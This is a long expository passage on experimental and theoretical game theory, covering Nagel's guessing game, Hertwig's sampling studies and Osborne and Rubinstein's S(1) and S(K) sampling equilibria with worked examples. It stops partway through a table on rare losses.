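In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins a fixed prize. The average cannot exceed 100, so two-thirds of it cannot exceed about 67, and no higher guess makes sense. If everyone realises this, the limit falls to about 44. If everyone realises that too, it falls to about 30, and so on down to zero, the only Nash equilibrium. Common knowledge of rationality ruled out nothing in the game with the wide and narrow roads, but it leaves only one guess here, which makes this game a good test of whether people have such knowledge.

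Rosemarie Nagel ran the first experiments on this guessing game in 1995. Her participants' first guesses clustered around 33 and 22, and very few were near zero. A guess of 33 is right if the others average 50, as they would by picking at random, and 22 is right if the others guess 33. *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory* (Camerer, 1997) reports an average of 36.7 and a median of 33 for 67 German students. Statistical studies that Camerer reviews also suggest that most players look only one or two steps ahead, which is the starting point of the level-k models discussed later.

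Camerer and two colleagues had groups of seven students in Singapore play ten rounds, with a target of 70% of the average. The players learned the result after each round.

| Round | Average guess | Median guess | Share guessing 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.1 | 50 | 2% |
| 2 | 31.2 | 28 | 3% |
| 4 | 18.8 | 15 | 0% |
| 6 | 15.3 | 10 | 5% |
| 10 | 13.9 | 6 | 19% |

Guesses fell quickly and then more slowly. Players could have moved towards zero without learning to reason their way to equilibrium, by simply guessing 70% of the previous round's average. This rule doesn't require them to think about what the others think. If everyone had followed it, the average in round 2 would have been 32.2, very close to the actual figure.

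Education did not make much difference either. Camerer had many kinds of people play the game once, for a $20 prize. The average guess was 24.3 among portfolio managers, 27.4 among people with economics PhDs, 32.5 among American high school students and 37.8 among chief executives. Only about 10% of people in the highly educated groups guessed zero, and they did not win. In a group that guessed like the economists, the winning guess would have been about 19.

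The guessing game is not evidence against maximisation, because a player who expects the others to average 27 and guesses 19 is still maximising. The results are evidence against common knowledge of rationality and against the assumption that players start with correct beliefs about each other. A player who assumes that everyone else is fully rational will usually lose to someone who has a better idea of how people think.

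### What players look at

A player's choice often doesn't show how she reasoned, so some experimenters also record what information she uses. In one series of experiments, two players bargained over a sum of money. Player 1 proposed a division. If player 2 refused, the sum shrank and player 2 made a proposal. If player 1 refused that, the sum shrank again and player 1 made a final proposal. If player 2 refused the final proposal, both got nothing.

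Suppose the sums are $5, $2.50 and $1.25. Players who care only about money can solve the game by working backwards. In the last round, player 1 could keep almost all of the $1.25, because player 2 would get nothing by refusing. In the second round, player 2 must therefore offer $1.25 and can keep the other $1.25. So in the first round player 1 should offer about $1.25 and keep $3.75.

Untrained players usually offered more than this, though no more than half. By itself, that is weak evidence about how they reasoned. In a simpler game with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, people refuse offers of less than 20% of the money about half the time, apparently because they find them unfair, so a player who can work backwards might still make a generous offer to avoid a refusal.

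The records of what players looked at are harder to explain away. The sums were hidden in boxes on a computer screen, and players had to open a box with the cursor to see its sum. Camerer reports that they usually opened the first-round box first and spent longest on it. In 19% of trials they never opened the second-round box, and in 10% they never opened the third. The equilibrium offer is the second sum minus the third, so a player who has not seen both cannot have worked it out. Ignoring later rounds was quite sensible, since nearly 90% of trials ended with the first offer. Johnson, Camerer, Sen and Rymon published a full account of this work in 2002.

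Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta used a similar method in 2001 to study games in which two players choose at the same time. Their participants could look up their own payoffs and their opponent's for each combination of actions. Many participants' choices and look-ups fitted simple rules with one or two steps of reasoning better than they fitted equilibrium.

The game of the two roads shows why it matters whether a player looks at her opponent's payoffs. Rowena's probabilities in the mixed equilibrium are the ones that keep Colin indifferent, so they depend only on his payoffs, and she cannot work them out without looking at those. The pure equilibria also require her to predict his choice, which she cannot do from his incentives if she doesn't know them. She might still reach an equilibrium by luck or from watching his earlier choices.

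Searches can rule out a method of reasoning, but they cannot easily show which one a player used. If one action is best for a player whatever her opponent does, she can ignore his payoffs and still choose as an equilibrium player would. A player who opens every box may still reason simply about what she finds.

### Learning from experience

Allais's subjects knew the exact probabilities, whereas the driver in the new town has to find out what each road is like by taking it. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev compared these two situations in 2004. One group of students chose between two gambles after reading a description of them. The other group saw only two buttons on a screen, each of which produced a random outcome from one of the gambles. They could press the buttons as often as they liked for free before making a single choice for real money. The typical student stopped after about 15 presses,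 or seven or eight per button.

In one problem, students chose between 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of 32 points. The gamble was chosen by 48% of those who read a description of the options, but only 20% of those who learned about the options by pressing buttons. According to prospect theory, people give small probabilities too much weight, but the students who pressed buttons gave this one too little.

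Small samples explain only part of this. In seven draws, a person has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48), and the gamble then looks worthless to her. But anyone who saw the 32 at least once in seven draws would have found that the gamble paid more than 4 on average, so about 52% should have taken it if people had simply compared averages. The actual figure is closer to 19%, the share who would have seen the 32 if people had relied on only two draws. Perhaps the students gave more weight to their latest draws and partly forgot the earlier ones. Later experiments have found the same kind of gap between described and experienced gambles, and Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig found in a 2018 review that it was larger when one of the options was certain.

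These experiments test the assumption that a player understands her situation, but they don't cleanly test whether she maximises expected utility. A careful maximiser who had pressed a button seven times and got nothing might reasonably doubt that it ever paid anything, and might decide that pressing it another hundred times wasn't worth her time. But a theorist who assumes that she knows the true probabilities will predict her choice badly.

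### Does a failure reveal the procedure?

Defenders of the standard model reply that people do better when they have practice, instruction or enough money at stake. Instruction has the clearest effect. After brief training in working backwards, players in the bargaining experiments made offers close to equilibrium and opened the boxes in the right order. Their untrained offers were therefore further from equilibrium partly because they had not thought of the method. Money has much less effect. Quadrupling the prize in Camerer's guessing games brought guesses only slightly closer to zero. Blavatskyy and colleagues found that the common-ratio effect appears more often when the prizes are large and hypothetical, but it also appears in many experiments with real payments.

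What a player learns from practice depends on what she gets to see. In the guessing game she learns the result of every round, but someone who tries a gamble a few times and sees nothing good may stop trying it and never discover her mistake. So the argument that practice corrects mistakes is strongest for situations that people face often and with clear feedback. People make many important choices, such as buying a house or entering a new market, rarely or without clear feedback.

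Many procedures can produce the same failure of expected utility, which is the more serious difficulty for anyone who wants to replace the standard model. A person might choose A and D because she overweights certainty, or because she treats 25% and 20% as roughly equal and picks the bigger prize, but sees 100% and 80% as different. Formal theories have not settled which explanation is right. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) measured both of Allais's effects over a wide range of gambles and found regularities that none of the leading alternatives to expected utility could explain.

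Trying each option once and keeping the better one does not explain Allais's results either. Someone who tries A and B once each has an 80% chance of seeing B pay $4,000 and then choosing it, so she takes the riskier option far more often than most people do. When she tries C and D, she has a 20% chance of seeing D pay and choosing it. She also has a 20% chance (0.25 × 0.8) of choosing C because it pays and D does not. Otherwise neither pays, and if she then picks at random, she will choose each option half the time overall.

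Hertwig and colleagues used the same two problems, but with prizes of 3 and 4 points instead of $3,000 and $4,000. The table shows the share of people who chose the riskier option.

| | B over A | D over C |
|---|---|---|
| Students who read a description | 36% | 64% |
| Students who learned by sampling | 88% | 44% |
| Trying each option once (calculated) | 80% | 50% |

The students who read a description showed the common-ratio effect, while those who learned by sampling showed the reverse. The groups were small, and the students drew more than one outcome from each option, so the last two rows may be close partly by luck. But the procedure predicts the direction of the effect correctly for people who have to learn what their options are worth, though it predicts the opposite of what happens when people are told.

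## How do players who try each action once choose?

The students who learned by pressing buttons sampled gambles with fixed odds, but in a game the odds depend on what other people do. How often the driver in the new town finds the wide road clear depends on how many others take it, and they may also have chosen their road by trying it out. A theory of such players needs its own kind of equilibrium, in which players' trials lead them to choose each action in the same proportion as the people they met during those trials.

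Osborne and Rubinstein proposed an equilibrium for players who try each action once. They called it an S(1)-equilibrium, where the 1 is the number of trials per action. Players could also try each action several times, but most later theory has kept to one trial, according to *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (2020).

### From trials to an equilibrium

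*Modeling Bounded Rationality* (Rubinstein, 1998) illustrates the procedure with two gambles. One pays $0 or $2 with equal probability, and the other pays $1 or $3 with equal probability. A person tries each once and chooses the one that paid more. The first gamble pays more only if it pays $2 while the second pays $1, so she chooses the first with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4. Her choice is random only because the results of her trials are random.

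In a game, the probability of each payoff from an action depends on how opponents behave. In a symmetric two-player game, let α be a distribution of play, so that α(a) is the probability that an opponent chooses action a. A player tries each of her actions once, each time against a new opponent drawn at random, and adopts the action that gave the highest payoff. If several actions tie, she picks among them with equal probability.

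Let w(a, α) be the probability that action a wins in this way. It is the chance that a does better than every other action, plus a's share of any ties: half the chance of a two-way tie for first place, a third of the chance of a three-way tie, and so on. The distribution α is an S(1)-equilibrium if

w(a, α) = α(a) for every action a.

The left side is how often people adopt action a after their trials, and the right side is how often the people they meet play it. When players have different roles, such as buyer and seller, each role has its own distribution, and the condition must hold for both.

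In the game of the wide road a and the narrow road b, let p be the probability that an opponent plays a. A player's two trials have four possible outcomes.

| Opponent's move when she tries a | Opponent's move when she tries b | Payoff from a | Payoff from b | She keeps | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 2 | 3 | b | p² |
| a | b | 2 | 1 | a | p(1 − p) |
| b | a | 4 | 3 | a | (1 − p)p |
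| b | b | 4 | 1 | a | (1 − p)² |

She keeps b only in the top row, so w(a, α) = 1 − p². In equilibrium this must equal p:

p = 1 − p², which gives p = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.62.

The symmetric Nash equilibrium, at p = 0.75, cannot last among samplers. Both actions have the same average payoff at that point, but a sampler has a 9/16 chance of getting 2 from a and 3 from b, so more than half of samplers choose b. Action a's occasional wins by 3 offset its frequent small losses in the average, but a sampler ignores the size of a win.

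When 62% of players choose action a, its average payoff is about 2.76 and b's is about 2.24, so the other 38% have settled on the worse action. Even so, the average payoff across all players in this game is 2.56, slightly more than the 2.5 in the symmetric Nash equilibrium, where too many drivers meet on the wide road.

Osborne and Rubinstein prove that every game of this kind has an S(1)-equilibrium. In the two-road example, 1 − p² falls continuously from 1 to 0 as p rises from 0 to 1, so the two must be equal somewhere. With more actions, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous function from the set of all distributions over actions to itself must leave at least one distribution unchanged. The function here takes the distribution players meet in their trials and returns the distribution of what they then choose. It is continuous because each w(a, α) comes from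 adding and multiplying the probabilities in α. Any distribution it leaves unchanged is an S(1)-equilibrium.

A game may have more than one such equilibrium. Suppose that a pays 4 against a and 1 against b, while b pays 3 against a and 2 against b. Then a does better in a player's trials exactly when she meets an opponent playing a during her trial of a. This happens with probability p, the proportion of players who choose a. Every distribution therefore reproduces itself, and the model rules out none of them. Nash equilibrium gives a sharper prediction here because it allows only three symmetric possibilities: everyone plays a, everyone plays b, or each player chooses a and b with equal probability.

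### Real trials and imagined ones

Osborne and Rubinstein offer two accounts of where the trials come from. In one, people from a large population meet in pairs, and newcomers join from time to time. A newcomer tries each action once, adopts the one that did best and never reconsiders. In equilibrium, newcomers adopt the actions in the same proportions as the existing population plays them, so their arrival does not change the population's behaviour.

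A newcomer needs to know only which actions she can take and how to recognise a better result. As *Stability strict equilibria* points out, she need not know that she is playing a game. Osborne and Rubinstein think it more natural for someone who knows so little to link actions directly to results than to form beliefs about everything she is unsure of. If she doesn't know how her own payoffs depend on what everyone does, sampling may be her only sensible option.

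She could also ask other people how their choices turned out instead of trying each action herself. But this works only if each action has someone playing it, because nobody can tell her the result of an action that nobody has taken.

In the other account, the trials take place in the player's head. Suppose a bargainer must decide whether to be tough or soft. She recalls one case where someone was tough and one where someone was soft, from her own experience or other people's, and picks whichever approach turned out better. Another bargainer with the same aims may recall different cases and make the opposite choice. Rubinstein prefers this account.

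The mental version, in which a player imagines trying each action, needs the stronger assumption that results come to mind with the right frequencies. If 62% of opponents play a, a player who imagines trying b must picture an opponent playing a 62% of the time. Osborne and Rubinstein compare this to the assumption in Nash equilibrium that players' beliefs are correct. The comparison is fair, but it means that the mental version shares one of the standard model's difficulties, because people may remember striking or recent cases more easily than typical ones. A newcomer who really tries each action meets opponents with the right frequencies even if she doesn't know them.

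### Comparing results against different opponents

In two rows of the table above, the player's opponents make different moves in her two trials. In these rows, a sampler differs from someone who reasons about her opponent, even in a simple way. Suppose a player instead imagined a single move by her opponent and chose the action that does better against it. She would choose b against a and a against b, so she would play a with probability 1 − p, and the equilibrium would be at 0.5. She can reason this way only if she understands that the result depends on her own action and her opponent's together.

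A sampler attaches a result to each action separately. She may choose action *a* because it gave a payoff of 2 and *b* gave 1, even though *b* would have given 3 against the opponent she met while trying *a*. She acts on beliefs about what each action leads to, but those beliefs do not come from any single view of what her opponent will do.

Now suppose that, whichever road a driver takes, the town pays her a bonus of 10 if the other driver takes the narrow road. This adds 10 to both payoffs in the column where the opponent plays b.

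| | Opponent plays a | Opponent plays b |
|---|---|---|
| She plays a | 2 | 14 |
| She plays b | 3 | 11 |

A VNM-rational player ignores the bonus, since she cannot affect whether she gets it. To find the mixed Nash equilibrium, we set 2p + 14(1 − p) equal to 3p + 11(1 − p). The bonus adds 10(1 − p) to both sides, which cancels, so p is still 3/4.

A sampler attributes the bonus to the road she was trying when she received it. If the other driver takes the narrow road while she tries a, she gets 14, more than b can ever give. Otherwise she gets 2 from a, less than b can ever give. She therefore chooses a with probability 1 − p, and the S(1)-equilibrium falls from 0.62 to 0.5. The winner changes in only one row of the earlier table. When the opponent plays a and then b, a used to beat b by 2 to 1 but now loses by 2 to 11.

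Whether this counts against the model depends on what the players know. A driver who had read about the scheme would probably ignore the bonus. A driver who only noticed that some mornings went much better than others could easily attribute the difference to the road.

### What affects a sampler's choice

A sampler only looks at which payoff was higher, so any change that keeps all the payoffs in the same order, such as raising the 4 to 10, does not change the S(1)-equilibria. A theorist using the model therefore needs only a ranking of the outcomes, not von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

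However, the ranking must cover every pair of outcomes. Finding a pure Nash equilibrium only requires knowing which action a player prefers against each of her opponent's moves. Finding an S(1)-equilibrium also requires knowing whether she would rather share the wide road or the narrow one, because a player who tries each road once may compare those two results.

If everyone plays the same action, a newcomer meets that action in every trial. She is certain to adopt it only if it does strictly better than all her other actions, since a tie would lead some newcomers to choose another action. So the S(1)-equilibria in which everyone plays a single action are exactly the strict Nash equilibria, those in which a player would lose by switching. In the game of the two roads, no such equilibrium exists for a single population, because the best response to either road is the other. If Rowena and Colin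 came from separate populations, though, there would be an S(1)-equilibrium in which everyone in her population takes the wide road and everyone in his takes the narrow one.

How a theorist lists the actions also matters. In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, the top action yields 1 against itself and 4 against the bottom action, while the bottom action yields 3 against the top action and 2 against itself. Players choose the bottom action only if their trial of the top action yields 1. If q is the probability of the bottom action, then q = 1 − q, so each action has probability 1/2, as in the symmetric Nash equilibrium.

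Now suppose that the top action appears on the list twice, under two names. A player tries it under each name and chooses the bottom action only if both trials pay 1. The condition becomes q = (1 − q)², which gives q ≈ 0.38. With ten copies, q is about 0.16, and it approaches zero as the number of copies grows. In the Nash equilibrium, q stays at 1/2 however many copies there are. This makes the model awkward to apply, because its prediction can depend on whether the theorist counts taking the same road at 8:00 and at 8:05 as one action or two.

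### Dominated actions

A VNM-rational player never uses a strictly dominated action, because some other action does better whatever her opponent does. A player who tries each action once may use one, because her opponent may act differently in each trial and the dominated action may happen to give the higher payoff.

If there are only two actions and a strictly dominates b, players never choose b in equilibrium. Action b can do as well as a only if the player's opponents make different moves in the two trials, and only for one of the two ways in which their moves can differ. The probability that a player chooses b is therefore at most p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a. This is less than b's current share of play, 1 − p, unless p is already 1. In equilibrium the two must be equal, so p is 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two people does better by betraying the other whatever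 the other does, the only S(1)-equilibrium is for both to betray.

Ties can keep players using a weakly dominated action, which is one that another action always at least equals and sometimes beats. Suppose actions a and b both pay 2 against a, but against b, a pays 1 and b pays 0. The only symmetric Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose a. But if everyone did so, every newcomer would see both actions pay 2, and half of them would pick b. In the S(1)-equilibrium, players choose a with a probability of only 0.59. If the tie were against b instead, and a did better against a, samplers would all play a.

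With three actions, strictly dominated ones can also survive. In Osborne and Rubinstein's example of a book exchange, two people each have two books, and each values her own books at 1 apiece and the other person's at 3. Each decides how many books to give away, with no promise of a return. Her payoff depends on how many she gives and receives.

| | Receives 0 | Receives 1 | Receives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
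| Gives 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Gives 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Gives 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Each book she gives away lowers her payoff by 1, whatever the other person does. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to keep their books and get 2 each, although they would get 6 each if both gave everything. Keeping all the books is also an S(1)-equilibrium, but there is another, in which 52% of people give nothing, 28% give one book and 20% give both.

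We can check the last of these figures, the 0.20 share of people who give both books. Giving both books gives the best result in two cases. In the first, the person receives two books in that trial, for a payoff of 6, and does not receive two in either of her other trials. This has a probability of about 0.20 × 0.80² ≈ 0.13. In the second, she receives one book in that trial, for a payoff of 3, and nothing in either of the others. This has a probability of about 0.28 × 0.52² ≈ 0.08. The two probabilities add up to about 0.20.

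Someone who kept her books and received none, then gave two and received two, may well conclude that giving is better. She is wrong, because her gift had no effect on what she received. But her mistake benefits the next person she meets, and people get about 3.4 on average, compared with 2 when nobody gives. Sethi's *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (2000) later modelled the newcomers' trials as a dynamic process and showed that equilibria containing strictly dominated actions can be stable.

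Even so, samplers never play a dominated action more often than the action that dominates it. Suppose giving one book comes out best in a player's trials. If the opponents she met when giving one book and when giving none were swapped, the trials would be equally likely, and giving nothing would come out best, because it does better than giving one book did against the same opponent. The dominating action is therefore at least as likely to come out best as the dominated one. The equilibrium shares follow this order, with 52% giving nothing, 28% giving one book and 20% giving two.

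### Sellers, locations and reservation prices

In some well-known economic games, such as Bertrand price competition, samplers end up making the same choices as Nash players. Two sellers with no costs each choose a price from a list, and buyers go to the cheaper seller or split their purchases if the prices are equal. If the steps between prices are small, the only S(1)-equilibrium is for both sellers to charge the lowest price, which is also the Nash equilibrium.

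A seller who tries the highest price on the list sells nothing unless her rival is charging it too, while the lowest price always brings in some sales. Even when the rival does charge the highest price, the next price down may do better, because she may have tried it against another rival charging the highest price and taken the whole market. The probability that the highest price does best is therefore lower than the share of sellers who charge it, so no seller charges it in equilibrium. The same argument then applies to the next price, and so on down the list.

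Harold Hotelling's location game has a similar result. Two competitors each choose a position on a line of customers, and each customer goes to the nearer competitor. Two samplers both choose the middle, as Nash players do.

Sampling can also select one of several Nash equilibria. Suppose a good is worth 4 to a buyer and nothing to its seller. The seller names the lowest price she will take and the buyer names the highest he will pay, each choosing 1, 2 or 3. If his limit is at least as high as her price, they trade at her price. Any outcome in which both name the same number is a Nash equilibrium, but in the only S(1)-equilibrium both name 3.

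A seller who asks for 1 always gets it. She keeps that price only if asking for 2 failed, which means the buyer she asked had a limit of 1. So sellers ask for 1 no more often than buyers set a limit of 1. A buyer keeps a limit of 1 only if the seller he met when he tried it asked for 1. Even then, higher limits may have done just as well, since he pays only what the seller asks. So if any sellers ask for 1, buyers set a limit of 1 less often than sellers ask for it. Both statements can be true only if no seller asks for 1 and no buyer sets a limit of 1. The same argument then rules out 2.

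When trade takes place at the seller's price, the seller ends up with 3 of the 4 units to be shared, even though the rule seems to favour the buyer, who never pays more than the seller asks. Buyers never see a high limit do worse than a low one against the same seller, so they have no reason of their own to hold out for a lower price.

Osborne and Rubinstein also apply the model to games in which players take turns, including the centipede game, where samplers behave very differently from Nash players.

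### Which axioms does a sampler violate?

A sampler ranks outcomes consistently and picks the action that seems to lead to the best one. Every action in a game is a lottery whose odds depend on the opponents, and she compares lotteries differently from a player in the standard model.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms describe a fixed ranking, but a sampler may choose differently each time she faces the same two lotteries. To compare her with the axioms, we can say that she leans towards A over B if she is more likely to choose A. This happens when a single draw from A is more likely to beat a single draw from B than to lose to it. Blavatskyy (2006), in *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner*, studied people who always prefer the likelier winner in a pair. A sampler leans towards the same lottery as they do, but may choose the other one.

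Blavatskyy shows that a preference for the likelier winner satisfies completeness and continuity. It also respects stochastic dominance, meaning that people with this preference choose one lottery over another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff and a better chance of reaching some. The gamble that pays $1 or $3 is better in this sense than the one that pays $0 or $2, but a sampler still chooses the worse gamble a quarter of the time.

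Transitivity fails. Consider three lotteries, each of which pays one of three amounts with equal probability.

| Lottery | Possible payoffs | Beats | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | B | 5/9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | C | 5/9 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | A | 5/9 |

A beats B in five of the nine possible pairs of draws, because 9 beats everything in B, and both 2 and 4 beat 1. B beats C and C beats A equally often. A sampler therefore leans towards A over B, B over C, and C over A.

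All three lotteries pay 5 on average, so a player who maximised the average payoff would be indifferent between them. But the cycle does not depend on the averages being equal. If the 9 became 900, that player would strongly prefer A, while the sampler would still choose C over A five times in nine. However, Blavatskyy proves that cycles cannot arise when all the lotteries share the same three possible outcomes.

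Independence also fails for these lotteries. Suppose one coin toss gives the player a draw from A or from C, and another gives her a draw from B or from C. Since she leans towards A over B, independence requires her to lean towards the mixture containing A. Each mixture has six equally likely payoffs, which makes 36 possible pairs. The mixture with A wins in 16 of them, the mixture with B wins in 17, and the other three are ties, so she leans slightly towards the mixture with B. The reversal occurs because C tends to beat A and lose to B, so mixing it into both lotteries helps the one with B.

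These failures could make a sampler's choices incoherent. Someone who compares three lotteries in pairs, with fresh draws each time, may find that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and not know which to take. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, proved that the probability of such a cycle is at most 8/27, or about 30%, when no two of the lotteries share a payoff. For the three lotteries above it is 7/27, about 26%, barely more than the 25% expected if every comparison were a coin toss. Most of the cycles therefore come from chance rather than a systematic tendency to cycle.

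A player in an S(1)-equilibrium does not get stuck, because she tries every action once and compares all the results together. But a third option can change which of the other two she is more likely to choose. If she draws once from each of A, B and C and chooses the one with the highest draw, she chooses A with probability 10/27, B with 10/27 and C with 7/27. When only A and C are available, she is more likely to choose C, but adding B makes her more likely to choose A than C. A VNM-rational player's preference between A and C would not depend on whether B was available.

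Favouring the option more likely to win can be reasonable. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, describe a contest that rewards whoever picks the portfolio that earns the most over the following year. Since the size of the lead doesn't matter, a contestant choosing between two portfolios should take the one more likely to win, even if her choices then form a cycle. In the game of the two roads, by contrast, a driver cares how much better one result is than another, but the sampler ignores this because she uses only the order of the payoffs.

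Butler and Pogrebna also looked for cycles in the choices of 100 students. In one set of three lotteries, the first gave a two-thirds chance of £15 and otherwise £3, the second gave £10 for certain, and the third gave a one-third chance of £27 and otherwise £5. The first will probably pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. About 60% of the students made choices that formed a cycle, but the cycle more often ran in the opposite direction. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) summarises an analysis of all eleven sets that allowed for careless errors. The analysis found the cycle that favours the lottery likelier to pay more in about 11% of preference patterns, and the opposite cycle in about 18%. When Birnbaum put each question to 22 people 60 times, 7 of them showed significant signs of intransitive preferences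 at least part of the time.

So some people have cyclical preferences, but a preference for the lottery more likely to win does not explain most of the cycles. The participants read the odds instead of drawing from the lotteries, so this is weak evidence about people who sample. People who had to learn about these lotteries by trying them might choose differently, as the students who sampled Allais's gambles did.

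## What changes when players take more samples or sample differently?

A driver who takes each road only once may try the better one on a bad morning. She could try each road several times and compare the averages. Or, if she already knows how long each road takes when it is busy and when it is clear, she could ask a few other drivers which one they use. Osborne and Rubinstein built a model of each method, and the two models can give different predictions for the same game.

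### Trying each action K times

Suppose a player tries each action K times, each time against a new opponent, and chooses the action with the highest total payoff, breaking ties at random as before. Let w(a, α, K) be the probability that she ends up choosing a when α describes how opponents play. The distribution α is an S(K)-equilibrium if

w(a, α, K) = α(a) for every action a.

In the game of the wide road *a* and the narrow road *b*, *a* pays 2 against *a* and 4 against *b*, while *b* pays 3 against *a* and 1 against *b*. With K = 2, a player meets four opponents in all. When an opponent plays *a* instead of *b*, the player's total falls by 2 if she is trying *a* and rises by 2 if she is trying *b*. Either way, *b* gains 2 relative to *a*, so her choice depends only on how many of the four opponents play *a*.

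| Opponents who play a, out of four | Higher total | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | a | the remainder |
| 3 | tie | 4p³(1 − p) |
| 4 | b | p⁴ |

She therefore chooses *a* with probability 1 − p⁴ − 2p³(1 − p), which can also be written as 1 − p² + p²(1 − p)². In equilibrium this equals p:

1 − p² + p²(1 − p)² = p, which gives p ≈ 0.64.

With one trial per road, the equilibrium was at 0.62.

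A player who tries each action once only needs to rank the payoffs, but a player who tries each action twice has to add them up. In one of the table's ties, the wide road gives a 2 and a 4 and the narrow road gives two 3s. If the 4 becomes a 10, the wide road has the higher total and the S(2)-equilibrium rises to 0.68, while the S(1)-equilibrium stays at 0.62. The K results from an action are in effect a lottery in which each result has probability 1/K, so Osborne and Rubinstein use von Neumann–Morgenstern payoffs whenever K is 2 or more.

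More trials also make the player harder to mislead. A bonus of 10 for meeting a driver on the narrow road, whichever road she takes, moved the S(1)-equilibrium from 0.62 to 0.50. It moves the S(2)-equilibrium only from 0.64 to 0.58, because her average bonus per trial tends to differ less between the two roads. In other games, a second trial matters more. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* shows that it can lead some players to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, which never happens in equilibrium with one trial.

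### What happens as K grows

For any K, a player in the two-road game chooses *a* if fewer than three-quarters of the 2K opponents she meets play *a*. As K increases, the equilibrium share of *a* moves slowly towards its value in the symmetric Nash equilibrium.

| Trials of each road (K) | Equilibrium share of a |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.73 |
| Limit | 0.75 |

Osborne and Rubinstein prove that if S(K)-equilibria approach some distribution α as K grows, then α is a symmetric Nash equilibrium. Suppose action y has a higher expected payoff against α than action x. For large K, opponents play almost according to α, and each action's average payoff over K trials is very likely to be close to its expected payoff, so x almost never does as well as y. In an S(K)-equilibrium, x's share equals the probability that x does best, so this share shrinks to zero as K grows.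 Only actions with the highest expected payoff against α can therefore have a positive share in α, which makes α a symmetric Nash equilibrium.

If a game has only one symmetric Nash equilibrium, the S(K)-equilibria must approach it as K grows, as they do here. Sampling also explains why players mix. In the Nash equilibrium they are indifferent, so they have no reason of their own to do so. With K = 100, the wide road is slightly better on average (2.54 against 2.46), but about 27% of players still get samples that favour the narrow one.

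The converse of the theorem is false, because some Nash equilibria are not the limit of any S(K)-equilibria. Osborne and Rubinstein give an example with three actions.

| | Opponent plays T | Opponent plays M | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|---|
| She plays T | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She plays M | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| She plays B | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If opponents play M and B equally often, all three actions have an expected payoff of 1. Every distribution that gives M and B equal shares is therefore a symmetric Nash equilibrium, including the one in which everybody plays T.

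Samplers also play M and B equally often in equilibrium, because if M were more common, B would win more trials, and vice versa. T always averages 1. When K is large, M's average is above 1 about half the time, and so is B's. These events are independent because the player tries the two actions against different opponents. T wins only when both averages are below 1, which happens about a quarter of the time. M and B split the rest equally, so the equilibria approach (1/4, 3/8, 3/8).

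### Is a VNM player a sampler with infinite K?

Bairagya and Chakraborty treat a player who samples infinitely many times as equivalent to a VNM-rational player, because the average payoff from K trials approaches the expected payoff as K grows. They add that the two players still form their estimates by fundamentally different processes.

The equivalence holds when one action has a higher expected payoff than the others, since the sampler and the VNM-rational player both choose it. It fails when expected payoffs are equal, as they are for the actions that players mix in a Nash equilibrium. A VNM-rational player may then choose any of them, while a sampler with a large finite K still chooses whichever happened to do best in the samples. In the three-action game, VNM-rational players could all play T, but samplers play it only about a quarter of the time, however large K is. Bairagya and Chakraborty's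 own model also treats ties differently for the two players. The sampler picks each of two actions half the time, while the VNM player matches the probabilities she expects from her opponent.

Osborne and Rubinstein show that this weakness extends beyond sampling. In one game with actions *a* and *b*, a player gets 1 unless both players choose *b*, in which case she gets 0. In a second game, she gets 1 unless both choose *a*. The only symmetric Nash equilibrium is for both to play *a* in the first game and *b* in the second. But given her opponent's equilibrium action, either of her actions gives her 1 for certain in both games. A rule based only on the payoffs she can expect from each action would treat the two games alike, so it cannot select *a* in one and *b* in the other. In equilibrium, her strategy must be a best response and must also make her opponent's strategy a best response,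 but her own payoffs give her no reason to satisfy the second condition.

### When more sampling hurts everyone

One might expect better-informed players to do better, but in one of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples they all do worse.

| | Opponent plays top | Opponent plays bottom |
|---|---|---|
| She plays top | 0 | 2 |
| She plays bottom | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that a player chooses top. With one trial of each action, top wins if it pays 2, which has probability 1 − p. If both actions pay 0, which has probability p², they tie. The equilibrium condition is therefore

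p = (1 − p) + p²/2, which gives p = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59.

The average payoff is 2p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 − p², or about 0.66. As K grows, players find out more reliably that top is never worse than bottom and sometimes better.

| K | Share playing top | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 |

A player gets something only if her opponent plays bottom, so each player who learns to avoid bottom lowers the payoffs of the people she meets. Sampling more still benefits an individual. If everyone else tried each action once, a player who always chose top would average about 0.83 instead of 0.66. But if everyone samples without limit, they all get nothing.

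In the two-road game, the average payoff falls much less, from 2.56 at K = 1 to 2.50 in the limit.

### Rare losses

Small samples are more obviously harmful when an action usually brings a small gain but occasionally leads to a disaster. Suppose a player can choose between a certain 0 and a gamble that yields 1 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 otherwise. The gamble loses about 9 on average, so a VNM-rational player who knows the odds turns it down.

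The probability that she never sees the loss in K trials is 0.99 to the power K. If she never sees it, the gamble seems to pay 1 every time and she takes it. If K is at most 1,000 and she sees the loss even once, her average is negative and she refuses.

| K | Chance of missing the loss and taking the gamble |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
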